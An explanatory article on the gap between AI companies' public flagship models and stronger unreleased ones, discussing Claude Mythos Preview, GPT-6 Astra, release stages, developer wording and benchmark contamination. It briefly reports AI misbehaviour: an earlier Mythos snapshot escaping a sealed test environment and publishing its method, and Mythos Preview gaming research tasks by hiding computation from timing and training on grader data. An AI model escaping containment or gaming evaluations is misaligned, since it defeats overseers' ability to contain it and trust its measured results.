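# The gap between an AI company's public flagship and its stronger unreleased models: what developers say and how outsiders check it

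## Models that exist before the public can use them

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind often have a model that is more capable than the best one they sell. A developer's flagship is the most capable model the public can use at a given time. An unreleased model is a trained model that the public cannot use, though the developer's staff or a few partners may use it every day. The capability gap is the difference in measured ability between the flagship and the best unreleased model on the same date. Outsiders cannot run the stronger model, so they estimate the gap from announcements, leaks, published results and comparisons after release.

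The gap matters to anyone who judges the state of AI by the products on sale, including governments. In *Under the Radar* (2026), the America First Policy Institute, a conservative US think tank, argues that a model's consequences for national security begin when a company has trained it, and that officials who watch only releases may learn of them months late.

### From training run to general availability

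A language model starts with pretraining, a long computation in which it learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that answers questions, carries out tasks and refuses some requests. Along the way, engineers save copies of the model, called snapshots, each usable on its own. Two snapshots with the same name can differ in ability and behaviour, which is easy to forget when reading about a model that nobody outside the company has tried.

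The name Claude Mythos Preview can refer to several versions of a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public. The test scores in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) come from the final snapshot unless the text states otherwise, but some of the alarming behaviour it describes came from earlier snapshots. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) recounts how an earlier version got out of a sealed test environment and posted details of its method on public websites. Anthropic also tests a "helpful only" version that has no safeguards.

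A developer's own staff are usually the first people to use a new model for real work. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Anthropic began deploying Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review for signs that the model might damage the company's own systems. Anthropic had never held such a review before. Staff then used the model heavily for coding and generating data, according to a companion risk report from Anthropic.

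Such work can contribute to the next model, and some developers now treat it as a stage with its own controls. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including a compulsory wait before a new model may help build a better one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait.

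In a restricted preview, only selected organisations get access. Anthropic first let a very small group try Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). In April it extended access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than forty other organisations that maintain important software. The terms allowed them to use the model only for cybersecurity.

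General availability means release to any paying customer or user. Anthropic reached it with a different model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June 2026 (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5 with weaker abilities in cybersecurity, biology and AI research. Anthropic reserved Mythos 5 itself for vetted users, so the public flagship was behind Mythos 5 in those fields from its first day. General availability can also be temporary. Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to either model, and Anthropic withdrew both from everyone. The department lifted its controls on Fable 5 on 30 June.

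Many models skip a stage, and some never reach general availability. An Anthropic official told Axios that the company had never formally planned to make the Preview version of Mythos generally available. The model the public eventually gets may be a successor.

### Why a stronger model is nearly always there

The gap exists mostly because preparing a finished model for release takes time. Suppose a company finishes a better model every *T* months and then needs *L* months to prepare each one for release. *L* is roughly the release lag, the time between a model's first use inside the company and its general availability. The company has a model stronger than its flagship for a fraction *L/T* of the time, or all the time if *L* is at least as long as *T*. For example, if it finishes a model every four months and needs two to prepare it, it has a stronger model half the time. Counting snapshots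 of models still in training raises the fraction, because a model may overtake the flagship well before its training ends.

AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each existed inside their companies for months before release. According to the article, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that had performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems and would not be released for months. A stronger internal model is therefore weak evidence of anything unusual, because a company would have one even if its progress were slow and its release process routine.

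A lag in months does not directly measure the gap in ability between public and unreleased models. As the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the same lag means a larger gap if progress speeds up. The gap is roughly the lag multiplied by the rate of improvement, so a company that halved its lag while doubling its rate of improvement would leave the public about as far behind as before.

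### Benchmarks and system cards

Developers and outside testers measure and compare models' abilities using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. One benchmark, CyberGym, measures how reliably a model can reproduce known flaws in real open-source software. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on it, compared with 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's flagship when the company made the comparison.

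A benchmark stops being informative, or becomes "saturated", when the leading models score close to the maximum. *Overview: Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that Mythos Preview solved every task in Cybench, another security test. A perfect score puts only a lower bound on ability, because a much better model would get the same score. Scores just below the maximum can also be hard to interpret. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Opus 4.6 scored 91.3% and Mythos Preview 94.6%. The gain is only 3.3 points, but it eliminated more than a third of the remaining errors. How far apart two models appear therefore depends on the test and on how the difference is expressed.

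A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, its safety tests and the decision about release. The 244-page card for Mythos Preview was the first that Anthropic had published for a model without making that model generally available. Outsiders normally have to wait until a model is released to get the fullest account of it, and that account is written by the developer. Anthropic corrected the Mythos Preview card the day after publishing it. Among other changes, it removed a quotation that it had attributed to Mythos Preview but that Opus 4.6 had produced.

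### Reasons for holding a model back

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because of the risk of misuse. In the company's tests, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws a program's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. That skill can help defenders repair software or help attackers break in, so Anthropic gave defenders a head start. Anthropic adds in a footnote to the system card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. The decision was therefore a judgement call that nobody could have predicted from the policy. The misuse explanation is slightly at odds with the official's remark that Anthropic had never formally planned to release this version. Both can be true, but in that case the security findings may have determined who got early access more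 than whether the public would get the model at all.

Safety testing can also take longer than training. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and did not want to start a race. He was praising his own company's culture, but giving up the chance to be first was clearly expensive. OpenAI likewise reported spending six months on safety research and revision before it released GPT-4. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that by late 2026 both companies were struggling to make their strongest models safe enough to release, and that some staff doubted it could be done.

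A developer may also hold a model back because it is expensive to run. Every answer uses computing power, and larger models use more of it. In March 2026 a misconfigured website exposed drafts of Anthropic's announcement of Mythos. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) quotes the drafts, in which Anthropic called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and promised to make it much more efficient before any general release. The prices are consistent with this, although they are an imperfect guide to costs because a company may change its margins. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at five times as much as Opus 4.6, according to The Economist's *Release tension* (2026), whereas Fable 5 came out in June at double the price of the Opus models. Anthropic therefore had two reasons to keep Mythos back, its danger and its expense, and outsiders have no good way to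 tell how much each one mattered.

A new model may also lack polish. Patel lists the work needed to turn a model that researchers can use into one that customers can use: building classifiers (smaller programs that screen requests and answers), designing interfaces, arranging secure hosting with cloud partners, dealing with lawyers and the press, and extra training on everyday jobs such as slide presentations, which the developer's own researchers hardly need. The America First Policy Institute gives the example of o3, OpenAI's second "reasoning" model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), which OpenAI announced in December 2024 and released four months later. The institute's explanation of such delays includes safety work and cheaper infrastructure as well as better performance, so o3 is an example of all these reasons rather than of polish alone. It still shows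 that a developer can have results worth announcing months before it has a product.

Finally, developers fear copying. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models to make cheaper versions of expensive ones, but a rival can do it too, by opening accounts and sending the stronger model a great many questions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) identifies the firms Anthropic accused as the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and adds that OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints. *Release tension* concludes that the surest protection is to deny access. The copying campaigns are well documented, but the idea that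 developers withhold models because of them is an inference, and Anthropic's stated reason for restricting Mythos Preview was hacking.

AI researchers expect commercial motives to grow. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about future models able to speed up AI research. Twelve mentioned keeping an advantage over competitors as a reason not to release such models. Ten mentioned scarce computing power, which a company can use either to serve customers or to do its own research, and six mentioned security or the spread of capabilities, including through distillation. The interviewees were people who agreed to talk, and they were making predictions about models that did not yet exist, so the counts show which arguments were circulating but little about how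 companies actually decide.

Ten interview participants made the main argument on the other side, that developers face financial pressure because they need revenue and have to impress investors. "Holding a model back is expensive," one of them, a startup founder, said.

### GPT-2 and staged release

The first well-known case is GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI initially released only a version with 124 million parameters, which MIT Technology Review put at 8% of full size. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as fake news, impersonation and automated spam. Press coverage turned this into "too dangerous to release", a phrase that does not appear in the announcement. In May OpenAI adopted what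 it called staged release, in which it published larger versions one at a time so that people could study the effects of each, while selected partners examined the bigger ones. It released a model with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. The digital-rights group EFF objected to OpenAI hinting at dangers without evidence, The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* called for full release, and others dismissed the affair as a publicity stunt. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought that staging achieved little because the work was so easy to replicate, and by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. This does not settle who was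 right, because one would expect to see little harm whether the model had been harmless all along or nine months' warning had helped.

### Later cases

For some years afterwards, developers mostly preferred to test a model, add safeguards and release it. The cases relevant to today's gap start with o3 and the olympiad model. Astra, an OpenAI model, came after Mythos Preview. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) discussed on 4 September how Astra writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors. In the autumn, unreleased models produced major mathematical results. An OpenAI model helped to generate solutions to hundreds of problems, and an Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven for more than 150 years.

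| Model | Developer | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI | Announced December 2024; released April 2025 |
| Olympiad model | OpenAI | Summer 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Internal use from 24 February 2026; leak in March; announced 7 April |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Released 9 June 2026 |
| Astra | OpenAI | Early September 2026 |
| Unreleased mathematics model | OpenAI | October 2026 |
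| Research version of Claude | Anthropic | November 2026 |

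## What developers say about a model they have not released

In the first weeks or months after a model is made, most of what outsiders know about it comes from the company that made it. The company's descriptions are worth reading because it has used the model and outsiders have not, but it also has products to sell and investors to please. Its statements are most useful as evidence when they include a comparison that others could later check, or when they go against the company's own interests.

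### Mythos, from leak to system card

The public learned about Claude Mythos by accident. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. One was a draft blog post, with headings and a publication date, in which Anthropic called Mythos "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed". The draft introduced a new tier of models, Capybara, larger and more expensive than Opus, previously Anthropic's top tier. Capybara and Mythos were apparently two names for the same model. Anthropic reported "dramatically higher scores" for it than for Opus 4.6 in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity.

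The leak was a press release that got out early. It was written for the public, so its adjectives deserve no more trust than those in any other launch post. It is better evidence of Anthropic's progress and plans. The company had finished training the model and already planned to start with a small group of users and give cyber defenders a head start. Anthropic made that plan before there was any public alarm about the model.

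When Nolan's magazine, Fortune, asked about the draft, an Anthropic spokesperson called the model "a step change and the most capable we've built to date". The spokesperson was otherwise more restrained than the draft, describing "meaningful advances". The statement Nolan quotes does not repeat the draft's boldest claim, that Mythos was "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic could not have known whether that was true, because it could not test OpenAI's and Google's unreleased models.

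The official announcement followed on 7 April. In the abstract of the system card, Anthropic described "a striking leap" in benchmark scores over Opus 4.6 and gave the model's "large increase in capabilities" as the reason for not making it generally available. Later in the card it used milder wording. The introduction describes an "appreciable leap", and page 13 describes Mythos Preview as a larger jump "than most previous model releases", so some earlier jump may have been just as large.

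Some of the drier phrases trigger obligations under a developer's own policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy says that if the company releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the report's analysis. Anthropic applied the phrase to Mythos Preview and published the discussion. It also wrote that the model's gains were above its previous trend, but attributed them to something other than AI speeding up its research. The cause matters because the policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed this threshold, but said it held that conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

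That policy did not require Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview, so the decision to withhold it does not show that the model had passed any particular threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic had withdrawn a commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's ability to control it. In the system card, Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks remained low overall, and that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would remain low even after a general release.

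### Project Glasswing as a form of release

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) sets out the terms of the restricted preview of the same name. The company promised participants up to $100 million in usage credits. After that they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it wrote back. They could use the model through Anthropic's own service or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. Elsewhere it called the arrangement a "gated research preview", though in most respects it was an ordinary commercial release limited to selected participants.

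Anthropic wrote that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but that it eventually wanted users to be able to deploy "Mythos-class models at scale", once it had safeguards to block the most dangerous outputs. Anthropic did not sell Mythos Preview to everyone, which would have contradicted the first statement. The second statement is much less specific because nobody has defined "Mythos-class". Anthropic could fulfil that aim with any model it chose to describe that way.

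Its statements about software flaws were easier to check. In April, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details for many flaws that had not yet been fixed. A hash is a short string computed from a text. Nobody can recover the text from the string, but once the text is public, anyone can recompute the string and see that it matches. Anthropic therefore could not change the details later without being detected.

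After the preview, Anthropic replaced its temporary list of partners with a standing program that gives some customers more access than others. On 6 October 2026 it announced that Glasswing's members would move into an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three levels of access. The program gives qualifying security professionals advanced cyber capabilities, with fewer of the usual blocks, in models including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

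### Selling the second-best model

On 16 April, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 to the public at the same price as Opus 4.6. It described the new flagship as "less broadly capable" than Mythos Preview. Companies rarely say at a launch that they have a better product most customers can't use. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* treats the comparison as a concession, and describes a chart in which Opus 4.7 beat public models from OpenAI and Google on several key benchmarks but fell short of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's announcement was its most direct statement about the capability gap up to that point, because it compared a flagship with a stronger unreleased model on the same date.

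The cybersecurity gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview reflects both advances in Mythos Preview and Anthropic's deliberate efforts to limit Opus 4.7. While training Opus 4.7, Anthropic experimented with ways to reduce its cyber skills specifically. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.7 to Remind Everyone How Great Mythos Is* reports that the model did slightly worse than Opus 4.6 at reproducing known software flaws, and suggests that its new safeguards may be the reason.

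Some users had complained for weeks that Opus 4.6 was getting worse, and some speculated that Anthropic was saving money or moving scarce computing power to Mythos. Anthropic denied making any changes to redirect computing resources. If the users were right, the gap between the two models would have widened because the public one had declined, and the Mythos announcements would not have revealed this.

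### OpenAI and the arrival of Astra

OpenAI used to save its strongest language for the day a model went on sale. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) called o3 and the smaller o4-mini "a step change in ChatGPT's capabilities". In August, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) promised "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models" and called GPT-5 "our best AI system yet". By then OpenAI already had the model that had reached gold-medal standard on olympiad problems. It may not have counted research models, or it may have thought the olympiad model worse overall, but customers had no way to tell which.

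OpenAI started talking about Astra earlier. On 1 August 2026 it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which credited the results in its third paragraph to "an internal version of Astra, our next major model". In *OpenAI Smuggled the Announcement of Astra, Its Next AI Model*, Gizmodo could not work out whether the product would be called GPT-5.6 or GPT-6, and OpenAI did not answer its questions. Introducing a model through proofs has an advantage over describing it, because mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model. But the software developer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had spent money on without solving them.

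Developers do not announce all of their unreleased models. A security incident in July 2026 led OpenAI to reveal an "internal-only research prototype" that was more capable than its public flagship and that it had never intended to release.

Six days after naming Astra, OpenAI made a more consequential statement about it. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the rulebook it uses for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if it meets either of two conditions:

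- it can find previously unknown flaws and build working exploits for them, at all levels of severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human help;
- it can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack from start to finish against hardened targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and told the White House it planned to delay the release. On 1 September, after more testing, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold. This was far more definite than "step change", because the threshold has a written definition and reaching it obliged OpenAI to add safeguards during development and before release. But OpenAI made the decision itself, and "cannot rule out" is a very easy standard to meet, because any sufficiently inconclusive test would satisfy it.

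In the September post, OpenAI also mentioned in passing that it had held back some larger training runs for "future versions of Astra" and had restarted a big one on 28 August. It was therefore already training a successor before any customer could use Astra.

According to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), the Trump administration reviewed Astra before the public saw it, under a voluntary framework that can give officials up to 30 days of access. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders learned that a review had taken place but little about what it involved. The government had also intervened over GPT-5.6 in June. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who attributed that intervention to the model's "Mythos-like" capability, a comparison to a model that few people had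 used.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations and over the following days to paying ChatGPT customers and developers. OpenAI says its staff had already been using it for weeks. The company kept the most advanced cybersecurity features for a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported two days earlier. OpenAI's published cyber results came partly from tests without the production safeguards and partly from a version with special access for defenders. The model that ordinary customers got therefore had the same name as the one in the charts but would refuse some of the tasks used in OpenAI's tests.

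### What the wording commits a company to

Developers describe their models in four main ways. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra*, both from the Astra launch, give examples of two of these ways.

| Type of wording | Example | What the company commits itself to | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative with a limited scope | Astra is "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" (OpenAI) | None of its earlier public models is better | An older public model that is better overall |
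| Comparison with the predecessor | Mythos Preview is "a striking leap" over Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Much higher scores than a named public model | Fair tests that find little difference |
| Comparison with the unreleased model | Opus 4.7 is "less broadly capable" than Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | It has a stronger model now | Opus 4.7 matching Mythos Preview across a broad range of tests |
| New tier or generation | Astra is "a new generation of intelligence" (OpenAI) | A new name, and often a new price | Almost nothing |

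The phrase "ever broadly deployed" leaves room for a better model inside the company. In an interview that Axios published on the day of the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked people to "take our word for it" that "much, much, much more capable models" were coming soon. He gave no names, dates or measures, so his remark would be very hard to prove wrong. Anthropic's phrase in March, "the most capable we've built to date", was bolder because it covered every model the company had ever made, not only those on sale. A narrowly worded superlative may be a weak hint that a stronger model exists, but lawyers also prefer narrow wording.

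A claim that a model is the developer's most capable "to date" can also become outdated quickly. Anthropic introduced Opus 4.6 in February 2026 as "our most capable model to date", and by 24 February its staff were using an early version of Mythos Preview.

A claim to have the best model is hardest to defend when it has no stated scope. OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", and *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the company claimed to have surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. Astra led on many of the tests OpenAI listed, but three Anthropic models scored higher on one composite index in the same tables. The tables include Anthropic's Fable and Opus models but not the restricted Mythos 5, so OpenAI was claiming to beat models it had not tested.

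A claim that a model improves on its predecessor depends on the baseline, and the baseline varies between uses of "step change". OpenAI applied the phrase in 2025 to the abilities of ChatGPT, a product. Anthropic's spokesperson applied it in March 2026 to a model measured against everything the company had built. In September OpenAI announced "a step change in professional work", which is one field of use. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*, a product page, describes the earlier Opus 5 as "a step-change improvement for the Opus tier". Mythos belongs to the tier above, so a model could be a step change for Opus and still be no better than what Anthropic already had.

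Taken literally, a step change is a break in a trend. To test for one, someone would have to measure a series of earlier models, fit a line to the results and decide in advance how large a departure from it counts. Anthropic came closest to this when it said in the system card that Mythos Preview's gains were above trend, a claim it could support with a capability index. Without a number, claims of a "leap" or "step change" are too vague to be proved wrong unless the new model turns out hardly better than the old one.

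A developer's comparison with its unreleased model tells outsiders the most about the gap, but it is also the claim they are least able to check. The word "broadly" also leaves room for Opus 4.7 to be better at some things. Anthropic later wrote, with a similar hedge, that Opus 5.5 performs at the level of Fable 5.1 "on most work". Any paying customer can test that claim because both models are on sale. In April, only Anthropic and the people it had given access could compare Opus 4.7 with the unreleased model.

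Names for tiers and generations are mostly branding. The leaked draft did make a factual claim, that Capybara was larger than Opus, but outsiders cannot measure a model whose weights they do not have. By April, Anthropic was writing about "Mythos-class" models instead. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra a "generational leap" and ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, and Brockman left users to decide whether Astra qualified. OpenAI did give one concrete fact in support of a new generation, that it had trained Astra in its largest run ever, on more than 100,000 processors at a site in Texas, but the scale of training does not measure what the model can do.

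### The charge that withholding is marketing

Several critics think that holding a model back is a way of advertising it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, calls it a routine, "Scare, hype, release", and traces it to GPT-2. The people behind OpenAI's announcement in 2019 included Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, all of whom later moved to Anthropic. Marcus is right that in both cases a company warned about a model, received a great deal of attention and released that model or a relative of it within the year. But a sincerely cautious company would follow the same sequence, using the time between the warning and the release to prepare. OpenAI eventually released GPT-2 in full, whereas the public version of Mythos 5 was weaker in the fields Anthropic had worried about, which counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour.

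Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, focuses more on the size of the improvement. He argues that language models have been finding software flaws for years, and the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview on CyberGym looks to him like "solid incremental progress". Companies can also tune their models to such tests. He concedes that the model is hard to judge while Anthropic keeps it private. The same scores also mean that Mythos Preview failed about half as often as Opus 4.6, but they don't measure how much more damage an attacker could do with it.

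Gizmodo saw the launch of Opus 4.7 as promotion for Mythos Preview, calling Opus 4.7 a "watered-down version" of the product that Anthropic really wanted people to think about. That fairly describes the effect. But if Anthropic had left Mythos Preview out of its charts, critics could have accused it of hiding how far behind the public model was, and outsiders would have known less.

Altman, who runs Anthropic's main competitor, told Axios that "doomerism" in pursuit of power or control was "really bad", though he named nobody.

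Some of the hype also comes from people who repeat the claims. *Project Glasswing* says that AI models can "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a summary of Anthropic's documents, makes the even stronger claim that an AI "can break into almost any computer on Earth".

Anthropic's defenders can point first to the system card, which includes examples of the model falling short of Anthropic's own research staff, accounts of reckless behaviour, and problems Anthropic found in its own safety processes. Anthropic also wrote that catastrophic risks remained low, which a company that wanted only to frighten people would have had little reason to add. Such a long and candid document is hard to reconcile with the idea that the announcement had no substance, though it can also be good publicity.

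The restricted access is also evidence, because it let people outside Anthropic see the model. Engineers at large technology companies, including some of Anthropic's competitors, used Mythos Preview for weeks, and Anthropic also gave it to outside testers, including government organisations. Making false claims about the model to these people would have been risky. The partners' praise is weaker evidence than their access, because Anthropic was giving them free credits, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell its models through their clouds.

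Anthropic gave up two months of general sales of Mythos Preview between April and June, which a company does not usually do just for publicity. It is unclear how much money it gave up. If its computing power was already fully in use, selling Mythos Preview would have meant selling less of something else, and the leaked draft had described the model as expensive to run and not ready for general release. The $100 million in credits probably cost Anthropic less than that, assuming that it counted them at list price and that its prices include a margin.

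Withholding Mythos Preview was probably both a real precaution and good for business. The motive matters less for estimating the gap than it might seem, because claims that promote a model can also be accurate.

### Which way companies are likely to err

A developer can profit from an unreleased model without selling it. In files that Anthropic left exposed in March, Nolan found plans for an invitation-only retreat where the heads of large European companies would "experience unreleased Claude capabilities". Gizmodo, citing The Information, reports that Altman demonstrated Astra to federal officials in Washington in the week before OpenAI named it. Customers who expect something much better within months have a reason not to switch to a rival, and investors have a reason to keep investing. Exaggeration is also fairly safe, because the company usually has a newer model to talk about by the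 time the public can test the one it described.

Developers also have reasons to play a model down. Customers who hear too much about the next model may put off paying for the current one, which was the obvious risk in launching Opus 4.7 as second best. Governments may also step in, as the US government did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and then, less forcefully, with GPT-5.6.

A company's own rules can require delay and extra safeguards if it reports that a model is highly capable. OpenAI faced both when it announced that Astra was the first model to reach a "Critical" level in cyber skills. That makes the claim more believable than anything in the launch post, even though a sales team could use it. Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold for automated research was the convenient one for the company, and Anthropic was unusually unsure of it. Companies are therefore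 more likely to overstate a new model's abilities in general praise, and more likely to understate them when they say the model falls just short of a threshold that would trigger restrictions.

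## The developer's own test scores and capability index

A developer can quantify how much better an unreleased model is by publishing its scores on separate benchmarks, or by combining many benchmarks into one index and tracking it over time. Anthropic did both for Mythos Preview, and its index gives a direct estimate of how far the model was ahead of the one Anthropic was selling. But Anthropic chose most of the tests, ran them itself and graded some of the answers with its own models, so the methods need as much attention as the results.

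### Scores against Opus 4.6

In the system card, Anthropic set Mythos Preview's scores beside those of Opus 4.6 and beside published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A selection:

| Benchmark | Task | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Better of the two rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported problems in real software | 80.8% | 93.9% | 80.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
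| SWE-bench Pro | The same, with larger and harder problems | 53.4% | 77.8% | 57.7% (GPT-5.4) |
| USAMO 2026 | Writing proofs for the US mathematical olympiad | 42.3% | 97.6% | 95.2% (GPT-5.4) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Expert questions from many fields | 40.0% | 56.8% | 44.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer by mouse and keyboard | 72.7% | 79.6% | 75.0% (GPT-5.4) |
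| MMMLU | Academic questions in 14 languages other than English | 91.1% | 92.7% | 92.6–93.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

Mythos Preview's gains over Opus 4.6 range from 1.6 points to more than 55. The largest gain, on the olympiad, is also the most misleading, because Opus 4.6 was weak at proofs and GPT-5.4 already scored 95.2%. Anthropic was mostly catching up with a competitor on that test. On SWE-bench Pro, by contrast, Mythos Preview was 20 points ahead of the better rival. The comparison with Opus 4.6 measures the gap between Anthropic's own models and is much less useful for judging how far Mythos Preview exceeded what the public could already use.

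A proof has no answer key, so the score also depends on how it is graded. Anthropic had Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite each proof in neutral language, had three models grade it, and took the lowest of the three grades. Two of the graders were Anthropic's, including Mythos Preview itself. This probably didn't inflate the score much, since Gemini, the third grader, found nothing wrong with 58 of the 60 solutions. MathArena, an outside project whose grading method Anthropic copied, had scored Opus 4.6 at 47.0%, compared with Anthropic's 42.3%, a difference far too small to affect the conclusion.

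Changing the test conditions can improve a result as much as changing the model. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Mythos Preview scored 82% under the standard time limits and 92.1% when Anthropic used corrected tasks and allowed about four times as long. In another test, Anthropic asked its models to speed up a low-level computing routine. Mythos Preview made it 399 times faster and Opus 4.6 made it 190 times faster, but Opus 4.6 made it 427 times faster with an experimental scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work).

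Mythos Preview also found two ways of cheating that Anthropic had not seen before in these research tasks. It moved computation outside the timed part of the program, and in a forecasting task it found the data that the grader would use and trained on it. Anthropic excluded the affected trials, and people checked every trial that got the top score, but outsiders have to trust that all the cheating was caught.

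### Answers in the training data

Benchmark questions and their answers often end up on the web, and developers train their models on text from the web. A model may then repeat an answer it has seen rather than work it out, a problem known as contamination. Contamination widens the gap between two models' scores only if it raises the newer model's score more.

The SWE-bench problems come from public software projects, so the real fixes are online. Anthropic found signs of memorisation in all three versions of the test that it examined. It had a Claude model compare each proposed fix with the real one and estimate the probability that it was memorised, discounting any similarity that a competent programmer would produce anyway. A simpler program looked for copied comments. If either check flagged any attempt by any model, Anthropic dropped the problem and rescored every model on the rest.

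At Anthropic's reference setting, the filter removed 8–15% of the problems, and Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The original leads were 13 points on SWE-bench Verified and 24 on SWE-bench Pro, so memorisation that the filter could detect explains only a small part of them. No single threshold is obviously right, so Anthropic also tried the whole range of settings, and the lead remained. However, as Anthropic put the suspect problems back, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about level. Anthropic acknowledges that this is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some hard problems that the older models could not solve.

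Most of the questions and answers in CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, were in the training text. Anthropic rewrote 100 items to change the right answer while keeping the difficulty about the same, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. A model that relied on memory should do worse on the rewritten items, but Mythos Preview did better, as did the models from OpenAI and Google. For MMMU-Pro, a similar test based on exams and textbooks, Anthropic could not produce enough equivalent questions and left the result out of the card.

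Anthropic ran the model on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, without web access or extended reasoning, and it still answered 24.0% of the questions correctly. Some of those answers involved deduction, but among short answers, which left little room for it, the figure was 15.1%. The olympiad questions are the least likely to have been in the training data, because the olympiad took place in late March 2026, after Anthropic had stopped collecting that data.

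These checks make it unlikely that contamination produced the gap over Opus 4.6. They don't show how to combine a gain of 1.6 points on one test with a gain of 55 on another.

### How to put many tests on one scale

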